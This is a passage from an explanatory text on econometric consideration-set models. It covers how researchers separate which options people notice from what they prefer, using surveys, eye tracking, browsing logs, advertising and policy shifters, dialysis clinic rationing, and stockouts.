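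### Choosing a specification

The models' first stages differ greatly in how much they assume about which options people consider. The comparison below is for a market with ten options and consideration probabilities that are the same for everyone.

| Model | Possible choice sets | Free parameters in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1,023 | 1,022 |
| Alternative-specific, corrected for the empty set | 1,023 | 10 |
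| Alternative-specific, one option always present | 512 | 9 |
| Hybrid | 512 | 10 |
| Dogit | 11 | 10 |
| Default-specific | 2 | 1 |

The best guide to choosing a model is how people come to have their options. Health plans often renew automatically, which makes a default-specific or hybrid model plausible. A first-time buyer has no default and may notice products one at a time. If products share a shelf or a web page, it may be better to let the whole group enter the choice set together. If a constraint is on record, such as the lack of a driving licence, the researcher can remove the options it rules out without estimating whether they were available. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire describe fixed rules of this kind as the most widely used method.

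Fit alone is a poor guide, because different first stages can match the same choices. In the insurance example, 90% of members keep their plan, which could mean that 20% look and see both plans, or that 40% look and half of them miss the second plan. If the insurance programme redesigned its comparison page so that everyone who looked saw both plans, 90% would still keep their plan under the first explanation, but 80% would under the second. A researcher with no other evidence should report both forecasts.

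Forecasts are even riskier when a policy changes attention. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* cautions that these models do not reveal how attention would respond to conditions outside the range of the data. Data on a $50 premium increase may show how many people start looking after such an increase, but predicting how many would look after a $500 increase requires a further assumption, such as a model of search costs.

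## Measuring directly what people considered

In the insurance example, choices alone could not show how many members had looked at other plans. A record of who opened the plan comparison page would help researchers estimate that number. Researchers get this kind of evidence by asking people what they considered, tracking their eye movements or logging the websites they visit.

If the record were perfect, Manski's sum over possible choice sets would shrink to a single term:

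P(C and j) = P(C) × P(j given C)

The researcher could then estimate consideration probabilities from the recorded sets, and tastes from the choices within them, as long as the unobserved reasons for considering an option were unrelated to the reasons for liking it. In practice, each instrument records these sets with its own kinds of error.

| Instrument | What it records | Considered options it misses | Options it wrongly counts |
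|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Brands a person names or ticks on a list | Those the person forgot or didn't think worth mentioning | Familiar brands the person never considered |
| Eye tracker | Where a person looks, and for how long | Those the person already knew and didn't need to look at | Those the person glanced at without taking in |
| Browsing log | Sites or pages a person visited before buying | Those the person saw on another device or in a shop | Pages the person visited for some other reason |

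### Surveys of awareness and consideration

A survey can ask separately which brands people have heard of and which they considered. Vitorino, Hortacsu and Honka (2014), in *Advertising, Consumer Awareness and Choice*, found that the average American bank customer in their data knew of 6.7 of the 18 banks studied but considered only 2.2. Chevalier (2014), in *Discussion of Honka, Hortacsu, and Vitorino*, pointed out that customers would have seemed less responsive to interest rates if the researchers had put all 18 banks in everyone's choice set.

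Even with the measured consideration sets, customers responded weakly to interest rates. Chevalier noted that 52% chose the highest rate, but picking at random from an average of 2.2 banks would give about 45%. Vitorino and colleagues found that the number of local branches and already being a customer of the bank also drove the final choice.

A researcher can survey one group of people and observe the purchases of another. Draganska and Klapper (2011), in *Choice Set Heterogeneity and the Role of Advertising*, combined a survey of brand awareness with separate data on sales and advertising. In a model of this kind, the researcher takes the mix of choice sets in the market from the survey and predicts a brand's share by averaging its choice probability across that mix. Draganska and Klapper found that ignoring differences in awareness biased the price coefficient and the brand constants downward,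 which would lead firms to set the wrong prices.

They also found that advertising made people like a brand more, as well as making them aware of it, so a researcher can't assume that advertising affects only awareness. In the published version of the bank study, *Advertising, Consumer Awareness, and Choice*, advertising worked mainly through awareness.

### Correcting for faulty memory

People forget some options they considered and report others they did not. Suppose 70% of those who considered a brand recall doing so, and 10% of those who did not consider it say that they did. If c is the share who really considered it, then:

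reported share = 0.7 × c + 0.1 × (1 − c)

If 40% of people report considering the brand, c is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (0.7 − 0.1), or 50%.

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the recall rate were 60% instead of 70%, the same answers would imply that 60% of people had considered the brand. Researchers can roughly estimate how often people make false reports by adding an invented brand to the survey. The recall rate is harder to measure, because the researcher has to know what people really considered. Checking whether buyers mention the brand they bought is a poor substitute, since they probably remember that one best.

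Each person's answer also remains uncertain. Of every 100 people in the example, 35 considered the brand and say so, 5 wrongly say they did, 15 considered it but forgot, and 45 rightly say they did not. Someone who reports considering it therefore did so with a probability of 87.5%, and someone who doesn't report it still has a 25% chance of having considered it. Instead of deleting the brand from the second group's choice sets, the researcher can treat the answers as evidence, as in the latent availability model, and weight every possible set by how well it explains them:

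P(j and answers) = sum of P(C) × P(j given C) × P(answers given C), over every choice set C that contains j

If the answers were always right, one set would get all the weight, whereas pure noise would give every set the same weight, in which case the survey would add no information beyond the choices.

### When the answers already express a preference

The formula above assumes that memory does not depend on taste. Suppose instead that half of the people who considered the brand liked it, and that 90% of those who liked it remember considering it, but only 50% of the others do. Average recall is still 70%, so the corrected rate is still right. But 64% of the people who correctly report considering the brand liked it, compared with 50% of everyone who considered it.

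Horowitz and Louviere (1995) argued in *What is the role of consideration sets in choice modeling* that if stated consideration is just another expression of preference, a model that treats it as a separate first stage is misspecified.

Suppose every commuter considers the car, the bus and the bicycle, with the earlier utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but names only the two that appealed most that day. Among those who name the car and the bicycle, 73% take the car, whereas a logit model of a choice between those two predicts 88%. To fit the 73%, the researcher would put the car's utility 1 above the bicycle's, when it is actually 2 above. Commuters tend to name the bicycle on days when it is unusually attractive, perhaps because the weather is fine, so the two utilities look closer than they usually are.

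The problem arises because the commuter's own tastes determine which options are left out. Leaving options out at random does not cause it in a plain logit model. Carson and Louviere (2014), in *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, simulated 200 people choosing from 25 options, then dropped every option whose utility fell below a cutoff. With about four options left per person, the three estimated taste weights were 39–51% smaller than with all 25. One ratio between the weights rose from 1.43 to 1.79, although Carson and Louviere describe the ratios as roughly stable. In a second simulation with a curved utility function, one ratio changed by almost half.

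The bias can hide the factor that matters most. Carson and Louviere mention beach visitors whose favourite beaches are all close to home. Distance seems unimportant when only those beaches are compared, though it may be why the visitors left out the others.

Carson and Louviere explain that finding different taste weights when consideration and choice are estimated separately is weak evidence that different tastes drive the two stages. Dropping the less attractive options would produce a difference even if the tastes were the same. A valid test needs a model that includes the single process as a special case and lets the unobserved reasons for considering an option be related to the reasons for choosing it. Horowitz and Louviere also showed how to use people's answers about what they considered as preference data, by assuming that they prefer every option they considered to every option they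 did not. This avoids the selection problem but assumes that one utility function governs both steps.

*Retrieving Unobserved Consideration Sets from Household Panel Data* (Van Nierop, Paap and colleagues, 2005) compares consideration sets inferred from choices with what people said they had considered. Students chose a laundry detergent from a picture of a supermarket shelf on ten occasions, and 55 finished. They also used sliders to rate how seriously they had considered each brand and how acceptable it was. The researchers then fitted a two-stage model to the choices alone. The inferred sets matched the students' answers about individual brands 78% of the time, compared with 66% for always guessing "not considered".

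This agreement doesn't refute Horowitz and Louviere, because preferences could drive both the choices and the slider ratings, especially the rating of acceptability. The effect of shelf space is better evidence. When the researchers gave a brand more space, students were more likely to report considering it. Extra space doesn't make a detergent wash better, although some shoppers may take it as a sign of quality.

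Students in the experiment also considered some brands about equally often but bought them at very different rates. They considered Arm & Hammer 20% of the time and Bold 23% of the time. When they considered Arm & Hammer, they bought it 56% of the time, compared with 20% for Bold. A two-stage model easily explains this difference, but a model with one utility function could also explain it if people disagreed more about Arm & Hammer than about Bold.

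### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records attention as it happens, so it does not rely on memory. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose a snack from a screen showing 4, 9 or 16 snacks. Each student made 75 choices and later got to eat the snack from one of them. The tracker recorded the student's gaze every 20 milliseconds, and a look of at least 50 milliseconds counted as seeing a snack. The students had already rated every snack, so the researchers knew which of the snacks each student saw was the one that student had rated highest.

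| Snacks on screen | Snacks seen, on average | Chose the best one seen | Expected from a random pick among those seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 30% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 20% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 18% |

The researchers' model replaces the full set of snacks with those the student saw. The student picks the best of these with some probability, and otherwise picks at random.

Where the students looked depended little on their tastes. The snacks they looked at were better than average, but only by 7–10% of the gap between the average snack and the best one on the screen. This favours treating attention as a separate stage, at least under time pressure. But tastes did affect when they stopped looking. The more they liked the best snack they had seen so far, the more likely they were to stop, so a student who looked at only a few snacks may have found a favourite early.

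Students also did not always keep considering a snack after seeing it. They chose the best snack 83% of the time when it was the last new one they saw, but only 38% of the time when they had seen it four looks earlier. A researcher who assumed that students considered every snack they saw would mistake some of this forgetting for dislike.

When people have more time or know the products less well, they can look where they expect to find something they want. Yang, Toubia and De Jong (2015), in *Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*, therefore model each look as a decision about what information to gather next. In their model, both the looks and the final choice provide evidence about tastes.

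### Browsing logs

Browsing logs can cover far more people than a laboratory can. In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2012) used a panel of 100,000 internet users in 2002 and 52,028 in 2004 to see which online bookshops people visited before buying a book. Buyers visited only one shop in the week before the purchase in 76% of cases, and only one on the day of the purchase in 90%, so the measured choice set depends on how far back the researcher looks.

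The log had other gaps. It covered only one computer per user, and it recorded the prices of books people bought but not of those they only looked at. The researchers filled in missing prices from other purchases, which were on average 10.8 days away. Some visits probably had nothing to do with books, since Walmart's site had 28,663 visits but only 183 book purchases.

To use the log, De los Santos and colleagues multiplied the probability of visiting a set of shops by the probability of buying from one of them. In their model, people visit another shop if the better deal they expect to find is worth the trouble of visiting, which the researchers estimated at about $1.35 per shop. The table shows the estimated percentage change in sales of *The Da Vinci Code* after a 1% price rise that customers come to expect.

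| Bookshop | Everyone sees all prices | People search, knowing how much they like each shop | People search, and learn part of this by visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −0.52 | −1.87 | −2.94 |
| Barnes & Noble | −1.16 | −4.35 | −6.25 |

As in the shop example, assuming that buyers considered every option makes them seem much less sensitive to price. In the middle version, an unobserved liking for a shop affects both whether people visit it and whether they buy there, the kind of link Carson and Louviere call for. But the log does not record when people formed their opinion of a shop, so the timing has to be assumed, and changing that assumption raises the estimate for Amazon by more than half.

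Transit smartcards and shop scanners record past choices, which can also stand in for the choice set. Carson and Louviere object that a household might have bought another brand if its price had dropped. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* proves that the method recovers tastes in a logit model if there are enough people and past choices, and the options and their features stay the same. In simulations, the method failed when the features changed between choices.

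### Treating looks, clicks and memories as clues

A click may reveal more about taste than a look does. In Lu and Hutchinson's (2017) model, online shoppers look at a link and click on it if its perceived value passes a threshold. A link they looked at but did not click may therefore be one they considered and rejected, and a researcher who counts only clicked links as considered will miss that rejection. Recording only whether a person viewed an option also loses information, such as how often they returned to it. *Search Duration* (Ursu, Wang and Chintagunta, 2018) models these return visits using data from a restaurant review site.

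How a clue should enter the model depends on whether it comes before or after consideration. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* recommends letting gaze and search rank affect an unobserved probability of consideration, instead of treating them as consideration. For example, people can be more likely to notice an option placed high in a list. Recall comes after consideration, so it belongs in the part of the formula that explains people's answers, with its own error rates. For clicks, and for recall that depends on liking, those error rates should vary with the option's utility. The researcher then needs a way to distinguish clicks that reflect attention from clicks that reflect taste, such as an experiment that randomly changes which links people notice.

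## Using variables that change consideration but not taste

Randomly changing which links people notice gives researchers a shifter that moves consideration and leaves taste alone. A market with one good shows why this helps. If people who consider the good have the same tastes as everyone else, the observed share is a product of two probabilities:

share = consideration probability × probability of buying once considered

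A product's share alone is not enough to determine the probability that consumers consider it or the probability that they buy it once they consider it. But if one variable changes only the consideration probability and another changes only the buying probability, the researcher can estimate each separately.

In the earlier shop example, only 40% of people had heard of the good. Price is the taste shifter, assuming it does not affect who notices the good. An advertising campaign then raises consideration to 60%. The last column shows a different campaign, which reaches nobody new but makes the good worth a dollar more to people who already know of it.

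| Price | Share before any campaign | After a campaign that informs | After a campaign that persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 10.8% | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| $10 | 29.2% | 43.9% | 32.7% |
| $6 | 38.1% | 57.2% | 38.8% |
| $2 | 39.7% | 59.6% | 39.8% |

Before any campaign, the share levels off just under 40% as the price falls. The level it approaches is the consideration probability, as with ever larger payments for taking the bus. Dividing the shares by 40% then gives the probability, at each price, that someone who considers the product buys it.

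Data from higher prices alone would be less conclusive. A consideration probability of 50%, with every buying probability a fifth lower, would produce the same shares. At $2, that would mean a fifth of the people who knew of the good turned it down, which becomes harder to believe as the price approaches zero. If the data don't include such low prices, the researcher has to use a formula such as the logit to extrapolate the curve to them.

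The informative campaign raises the share by 50% at every price. The persuasive one raises it by 40% at $14 but by almost nothing at $2, where nearly everyone who knew of the good was already buying it. Comparing a campaign's effect at several prices can therefore help show which kind it was.

### Advertising and personal computers

In *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, Goeree (2008) used advertising as a consideration shifter to study home computer sales from 1996 to 1998. The data covered 723 models from 15 manufacturers, and new models appeared so often that few buyers could have known them all.

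No available data recorded which adverts each household saw, so Goeree combined sales and prices for each model with manufacturers' spending on newspaper, magazine, television and radio adverts, and with a survey of households' media habits and computer purchases. A household's probability of knowing a model then depended on how heavily the manufacturer advertised it in each medium and how much similar households used that medium. For example, magazine adverts were more likely to reach high-income households. People could also learn about a computer without advertising, and were more likely to know one that had been on sale for longer.

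The exclusion restriction is that advertising does not affect how much people like a computer they already know. Even if adverts only inform, they could still be related to taste, because manufacturers may advertise their best computers most. Goeree therefore relied on differences in advertising that came from the competition each model faced. A model with many close rivals earns less per sale, so its manufacturer has less reason to advertise it. People who already plan to buy a computer may also start reading computer magazines, and so see more adverts. Goeree tested for this using the cost of access to different media, such as subscription prices, and found no significant evidence of it.

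The estimated median markup, the share of the price left after production costs, was 15%. Under the assumption of full consideration, the estimate was only 5%. Goeree explains the gap with an example of three identical products, each known to a different group of buyers. Each manufacturer has a monopoly over its own group, but assuming full consideration makes the products look interchangeable and competition look intense.

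This error is the opposite of the one in the shop example, where assuming full consideration made people seem too insensitive to price. The difference probably arises because the shop's researcher saw how sales of a single good responded to its price, while in Goeree's models the price responses for hundreds of computers were calculated from a few shared taste weights. Those calculations depended heavily on how many computers each buyer was assumed to compare.

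But assuming full consideration can still make a good product look bad, as it did in the shop. Apple's PowerBook G3 won very favourable reviews but had a small market share. Under full consideration, that small share implied low quality, and the estimated markup was around 1%. When Goeree allowed for many buyers not knowing about the computer, the estimate was about 11%.

It is less certain that advertising only informs, since Draganska and Klapper found that it also made people like brands more. Goeree compared the main model with one in which everyone knew every computer and adverts made computers more appealing. Using only observed features, the main model predicted market shares more accurately for four of the six leading manufacturers, though often not by much. It was also better at predicting when manufacturers would advertise several computers together. Actual spending on these group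 adverts fell below the level at which the main model implied they were worthwhile about 3% of the time, compared with 8% for the rival model. If advertising has only one effect, these results favour information over persuasion, but it may well do both. Goeree notes that a model could in theory separate the two effects, but ideally it would need data with enough variation, such as individual purchase records.

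### A reform that gave patients a choice

A policy change can also serve as a shifter. From January 2006, doctors in England's National Health Service had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals when referring them for treatment. *Free to choose?* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, 2016) used this reform to study where patients went for heart bypass surgery.

They compared January 2004 to March 2005 with January 2007 to March 2008, covering 32,714 patients. They left out the months in between because the health service introduced choice gradually, at first offering only two hospitals, and because the full reform needed time to settle in.

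Once patients can choose freely, their choices reveal their tastes. If tastes were the same before the reform, any difference between where patients would have gone then with a free choice and where they did go shows how doctors had limited their options. In the model, a hospital's death rate affects patients' preferences, being in the local health authority's area affects only which hospitals doctors offer, and distance affects both.

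Gaynor and colleagues found that patients responded more to the quality of care after the reform, which modestly reduced deaths and made patients substantially better off. Hospitals also seem to have improved their quality in response. The researchers checked whether only richer patients would benefit, and LSE's *free to choose the impact of healthcare reform* reports that poorer patients responded no differently from other income groups.

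These estimates assume that nothing else changed what patients wanted. The reform also gave patients more information about hospitals, partly through a website, and this could have made them respond more to death rates even if their options had stayed the same. The model accounts for waiting times, which fell on average from about 103 days to 66 between the two periods, but it would count any unmeasured change in patients' tastes as a change in their options.

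### Dialysis clinics that turn patients away

The hospital reform affected everyone at about the same time, but in California's market for kidney dialysis, Agarwal and Somaini found shifters that vary across patients and clinics. Most patients need several hours of treatment three times a week. Medicare covers most of the cost, so prices do little to limit demand, but clinics have a limited number of machines and nurses and may turn patients away. The records include where each patient received treatment, but not which clinics rejected them.

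With a single clinic, the model describes each patient by two limits: the farthest the patient would travel before preferring the outside option, and the highest caseload at which the clinic would accept the patient. The clinic treats the patient if the distance and the caseload are both below their limits. When there are several clinics, each patient goes to the one they like best among those that accept them. The model allows the two limits to be related, as they would be if clinics preferred patients who were especially keen to go there. The share of patients a clinic treats is then no longer simply the probability that a patient wants to go there multiplied by the probability that the clinic accepts them.

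Distance is the taste shifter, since patients dislike long trips but clinics are assumed not to care how far patients travel. The choice-set shifter is how far a clinic's caseload is above or below its normal level on the day a patient starts dialysis. Suppose the researcher sees what share of patients a clinic treats at two distances and two caseloads:

| Distance from the clinic | 10 patients above normal | 11 patients above normal |
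|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 30% | 27% |
| 6 miles | 26% | 24% |

When the clinic is 10 patients above its normal caseload, it loses 4% of patients if the distance rises from 5 miles to 6. At 11 above normal, it loses 3%. The 1% difference must be people who would travel 5 miles but not 6, and whom the clinic would accept at 10 above normal but not at 11. Repeating the subtraction for other distances and caseloads shows how many people have each combination of distance and caseload limits. Agarwal and Somaini extend the argument to many clinics by adding one clinic at a time. The argument covers only limits within the range of distances and caseloads in the data.

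If the clinic's caseload were always 10 patients above normal, the researcher would see only the first column of shares. The clinic would still lose 4% of patients when the distance rose from 5 to 6 miles. Perhaps 4% of people have a travel limit in that range and the clinic accepts them all, or perhaps 8% do and it accepts half. Agarwal and Somaini proved that varying the distance more widely cannot resolve this ambiguity. If only the caseload varied, the researcher could not tell whether the 3% whom the clinic loses at 5 miles when its caseload rises are all the people at that acceptance limit or only those who wanted to go there.

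In the shop example, a low enough price separated consideration from taste because people who had heard of the good had the same tastes as everyone else. Without that assumption, researchers can still use low prices to learn how many people know of the good, but not what the others would want if they heard about it. Researchers who lack one of the two shifters therefore need stronger assumptions about tastes or about how choice sets form.

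To estimate the model, Agarwal and Somaini assumed that the unobserved parts of taste and acceptance follow normal distributions. They found that a patient's first-choice clinic would accept them only 59.1% of the time. Many clinics accepted nearly everyone, while others were much more selective. Clinics were more likely to accept patients with private insurance or Medicare Advantage (Medicare plans run by private insurers).

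The evidence that clinics ration places is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentage. A clinic's caseload typically varied by about 4 patients around its normal level, but the estimated acceptance limits had a standard deviation of about 37 among patients with the same recorded characteristics. A typical change in caseload therefore moves the acceptance probability by less than 5 percentage points, so the estimated percentage depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. The model also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, rejection by one clinic does not make rejection by another more likely. This may be false for a patient with a complicated condition that the records omit.

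### Why the largest clinics look the most desirable

Suppose 100 patients live near two clinics. Sixty prefer the small clinic and 40 prefer the large one. The small clinic accepts only half of those who want to go there, so the other 30 go to the large clinic. The large clinic then treats 70 patients and the small one 30. A logit model that assumes full consideration would estimate the large clinic's utility as 0.85 higher than the small one's, but it is actually 0.41 lower.

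Standard models make this mistake because they assign the highest average utility to the clinic with the largest market share. In the California data, Agarwal and Somaini found that ignoring rejections overstated how much a clinic's appeal rose with its market share. It also made patients' tastes seem more varied than they were, as happened with the mixed logit in Tjiong's simulation.

Agarwal and Somaini found that adding caseload to the utility function, as if patients disliked crowded clinics, did little to reduce the bias. This approach also does not distinguish patients who leave from patients whom a clinic turns away. A clinic that becomes less appealing loses patients who were nearly indifferent between it and another clinic, while one that becomes more selective loses patients who may strongly prefer it and whose next choices may be different. When independent clinics lost patients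 by becoming less appealing, more of those patients usually went to the two largest chains, DaVita and Fresenius, than when the clinics became more selective.

If two clinics compete for the same dissatisfied patients, a merger gives them less reason to maintain quality. If patients turned away by one clinic often go to the other, the merged company may become more selective, because it can direct patients to whichever clinic would earn more from them.

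### Judging a proposed shifter

Researchers need a plausible reason why a proposed shifter affects only one side of the model. The same variable may be suitable in one setting but not in another. In the dialysis study, distance can separate taste from acceptance only if it doesn't affect which clinics are open to a patient. That condition may not hold, because doctors in California might mention only nearby clinics. Distance could not serve this purpose in the hospital study, because it also influenced which hospitals doctors offered.

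The shifter must also have a noticeable effect in the expected direction. When Agarwal and Somaini first compared each clinic's caseload with its intake, fuller clinics seemed more likely to take new patients, because growing clinics had more existing and new patients. The result reversed when they measured caseload against each clinic's normal level. Each extra patient above that level lengthened the time until the clinic's next new patient by about 1.6%. New patients also travelled farther when the clinics within five miles of home were unusually full.

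Patients who avoided crowded clinics could produce the same patterns. Agarwal and Somaini reply that unusual crowding is temporary. The correlation between a clinic's excess caseload in one year and the next was only 0.06, so crowding should matter little to a patient choosing a clinic to attend for years. But a full clinic may have only inconvenient appointment times left, which may matter to a new patient.

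Placebo checks test for effects where the shifter should have none. Existing dialysis patients already have a place, so a temporary rise in caseload should not make them leave. Adverts that only inform should not raise sales among people who already know the product. A check that finds no effect is reassuring only if the data were good enough to detect one.

The researcher should also calculate how much the results would change if the shifter did affect taste. Suppose the shop's campaign raises consideration from 40% to 50% and makes the good worth a dollar more. At $10, its share rises from 29.2% to 40.9%. A researcher who attributes the whole increase to consideration would conclude that 56% of people now know of the good and predict a share of 56% at $2, when the true figure is 50%. Similarly, if dialysis patients avoid crowded clinics, some apparent rejections are patients' own choices,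 and the true acceptance rate may be higher than 59.1%.

Randomising a shifter, as a website can do with the order of its search results, ensures that the shifter is unrelated to people's existing tastes. But it may still change how much people like an option, for example if they take a high position in the list as a sign of quality.

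## Using stockouts, new products and other changes in availability

Moving an option up a list may change how much people like it, but removing it avoids this problem. When a product sells out, what people choose instead can show how they rank the remaining options and which ones they notice.

### What happens when an option disappears

Suppose a canteen serves soup and curry. All its customers rank the two dishes in the same order, but they don't always notice both, and those who notice neither buy nothing. The canteen leaves out one dish on some days, with these results:

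| On the menu | Buy soup | Buy curry | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and curry | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Soup only | 50% | – | 50% |
| Curry only | – | 60% | 40% |

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, show how to infer both tastes and attention from such data. In their alternative-specific model, each option has a fixed probability of being considered, and people always pick the highest-ranked option they notice rather than choosing by the logit formula. Removing an option therefore raises the shares of only the options ranked below it. Soup's share rises from 20% to 50% when the curry is unavailable, but curry's share stays at 60% when the soup is unavailable, so the customers prefer curry.

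When soup is the only dish, everyone who notices it buys it, so its consideration probability is 50%. When both dishes are on the menu, customers buy soup only if they notice it and miss the curry:

20% = 50% × (1 − curry's consideration probability)

Customers therefore notice the curry 60% of the time.

A logit model with full consideration would also predict that soup's share rises to 50% without the curry, but it would predict that curry's share rises to 75% without the soup, because the soup buyers would divide between curry and nothing in proportion to their shares. A researcher can therefore tell which model is right only by removing the soup, the worse dish.

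As with the two dialysis clinics, the more popular option isn't necessarily the one people prefer. Soup would outsell curry if customers noticed it much more often.

The canteen does not even need to offer each dish alone. Since people buy nothing only when they miss every dish, the shares who buy nothing are enough to work out attention if there are three dishes. Suppose 20% buy nothing when the menu is soup and curry, 37.5% when it is soup and salad, and 30% when it is curry and salad. Then:

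(1 − soup's consideration probability)² = 20% × 37.5% ÷ 30% = 25%

This again gives 50% for soup.

The method depends on people being able to buy nothing. If customers who noticed neither dish looked again until they saw one, everyone would buy something. Manzini and Mariotti show in the 2012 version of the paper that the ranking of two options is then ambiguous. An even split between soup and curry could mean that everyone prefers soup but half don't notice it, or that everyone prefers curry but half don't notice it.

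They also prove that if attention to each option can depend on the menu in any way, every ranking fits the data. Even if attention doesn't depend on the menu, the same choices could arise because customers notice everything but are in the mood for curry only 60% of the time, and would otherwise rather have nothing than curry. If a waiter brought curry by mistake to someone who had ordered soup, that customer would be pleased if they had overlooked the curry, but not if they weren't in the mood for it.

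### Weaker assumptions reveal less

In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay make the weaker assumption that removing an option someone has not noticed does not change which other options they notice. Suppose a diner picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie, but picks pie when the salad is missing. The diner must have noticed the salad, or its absence would have made no difference, and must prefer soup to salad. But the diner may prefer soup to pie and overlook the soup when there is no salad, or prefer pie to soup and overlook the pie on the longer menu.

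Cattaneo and colleagues apply a similar idea to choice probabilities in *A Random Attention Model* (2017). They assume that when an option is removed, every consideration set that excluded it becomes at least as likely as before. Suppose soup's share falls from 40% to 30% when the canteen stops serving salad. Customers who had not noticed the salad would buy at least as much soup as before, so the lost sales must come from people who noticed both and chose soup, which implies that they prefer soup to salad.

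If no share falls when an option disappears, however, we can't infer anything about the ranking from this assumption, as Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* In the canteen's table, neither dish loses share when the other is missing, so ranking curry above soup requires the stronger assumption of independent attention. The basic random attention model also assumes that everyone has the same ranking. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) allows rankings to differ between people and to be related to what they notice.

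### An experiment with every possible menu

In *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), Aguiar and colleagues tested several models of attention in an online experiment with 2,135 Americans. Participants chose from menus of lotteries, and the researchers used all 31 possible menus of one to five lotteries drawn from a set of five. Every menu also included a guaranteed payment as the default. Participants had to do sums to find out a lottery's prizes, and the sums ranged from trivial to long across three levels of difficulty. Each participant faced the same menu at all three levels, so their tastes should have been the same each time.

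Participants took the guaranteed payment more often when the sums were harder, which suggests that some of them did not work out the lotteries. A model in which everyone considered every option still fitted the choices at the easiest and hardest levels, and the evidence against it at the middle level was weak (p = 0.09). But Aguiar and colleagues firmly rejected full consideration with the same tastes at all three levels (p < 0.002). The same tastes did fit all three levels if attention varied with difficulty (p = 0.66). In that model, each possible set of lotteries has an attention weight, and the probability that a participant considers that set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets that the menu allows.

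The model with independent attention, as in the canteen example, fitted the choices only at the hardest level. The experiment therefore supports independence more narrowly than *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* concludes. The model with a weight for every set passed every test, but passing was easier because that model is much more flexible.

The researchers estimated that limited consideration led at most 24% of people to choose a worse option at the hardest level, 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest. Everyone did the hardest version first, so practice may account for some of the difference.

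### Snacks that sell out

Shops rarely offer every possible combination of products, but stockouts change which products customers can choose from, just as patients' options change when dialysis clinics fill up. *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) uses data from 54 snack machines at Arizona State University in the spring semesters of 2003 and 2004. The machines reported their sales and stock about every four hours. Accounting for stockouts raised the number of choice sets in the estimation from 238 to 3,966.

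When a product runs out, its sales understate how many people wanted it, and sales of other products include purchases by people who would have preferred it. Ignoring stockouts therefore distorts estimates of demand for both. In *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution*, a study of drinks machines, Anupindi, Dada and Gupta found that observed sales gave biased estimates of demand even for drinks that rarely sold out.

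The four-hour reports also didn't show when a product ran out. If a machine had Snickers bars at noon but none at 4 p.m., Conlon and Mortimer knew how many of each snack it had sold in between, but not which sales came after the Snickers ran out. About 17% of their data came from periods like this. Leaving out these periods would bias the estimates, because products are more likely to run out when sales are high.

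Conlon and Mortimer instead used the demand model to estimate when each product ran out. Suppose 255 people pass a machine in four hours, and five of them buy its last five Snickers. If 5% of people buy a Snickers when there is one, the fifth sale will come after about 100 people on average. Suppose also that 4% buy a Twix while there are Snickers and 6% do afterwards. If 100 of the other 250 people came before the Snickers ran out, the machine should sell about 4 Twixes before then and 9 after. If it sold 26 in total, the best guess keeps the same ratio, with 8 sold before and 18 after.

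The Snickers may also have run out earlier or later, so the researchers average over every possible time, weighted by its probability. If n of the other 250 people came before the stockout, then:

expected Twix sales before the stockout = total Twix sales × average of [4% × n ÷ (4% × n + 6% × (250 − n))]

The percentages in this formula come from the demand model, which the researchers have not yet estimated. They therefore start with a guess, use it to divide the sales, re-estimate demand as if the divided sales were data, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. This is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, and no round makes the fit worse.

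The table compares mixed logit results from three ways of handling stockouts. The first row is for a fully stocked machine that 4,500 people pass in a week. The other rows show what would happen if the two best-selling snacks in each of five categories were missing all week.

| Prediction | Assume nothing ran out | Leave out unclear periods | Divide the sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly sales when fully stocked | 244 | 229 | 250 |
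| Share of lost sales that go to other snacks | 30% | 3% | 25% |
| Weekly profit lost | $36 | $47 | $40 |

Leaving out the unclear periods gave the most extreme results. Assuming that nothing ran out changed predicted total sales only slightly, but it changed predicted sales of some products a lot. Chocolate doughnuts were out of stock about a fifth of the time, and dividing the sales raised their predicted weekly sales by 23%.

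When the researchers ignored stockouts, a nested logit, which allows snacks in the same category to be closer substitutes, even predicted that people would buy fewer Ding Dongs, a chocolate cake, if two rival pastries ran out. Dividing the sales corrected this. But the corrected nested logit still predicted that 48% of lost sales would go to other chocolate bars, while the corrected mixed logit predicted 23%. Researchers therefore still need a good model of tastes, even with better data on availability.

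Prices in the machines did not vary, so the data could not show how people respond to price. The model also assumes that customers considered every snack in stock, but researchers cannot tell from a machine's contents which snacks customers noticed.

### Combining recommendations with stockouts

Recommendations can help with attention. Kawaguchi, Uetake and Watanabe studied recommendations on vending machines, and Aguiar and colleagues cite their work as an example of using availability to identify consideration.

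Suppose the canteen puts a "recommended" sign beside the soup. If the sign only attracts attention, raising the probability that a customer considers soup from 50% to 75%, soup's share rises from 20% to 30% when there is curry and from 50% to 75% when there is none. If the sign instead persuades everyone that soup is better than curry, soup's share rises from 20% to 50% when there is curry but stays at 50% when there is none. Sales on days without curry can therefore show whether the sign changed attention or taste.

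### When availability depends on tastes

These methods assume that the people who face one menu have the same tastes as those who face another. Popular products are more likely to run out, so stockouts are not random overall, but Conlon and Mortimer argue that the timing of stockouts is close to random. A firm can make a stockout less likely by adding stock, but it does not choose when the last unit sells.

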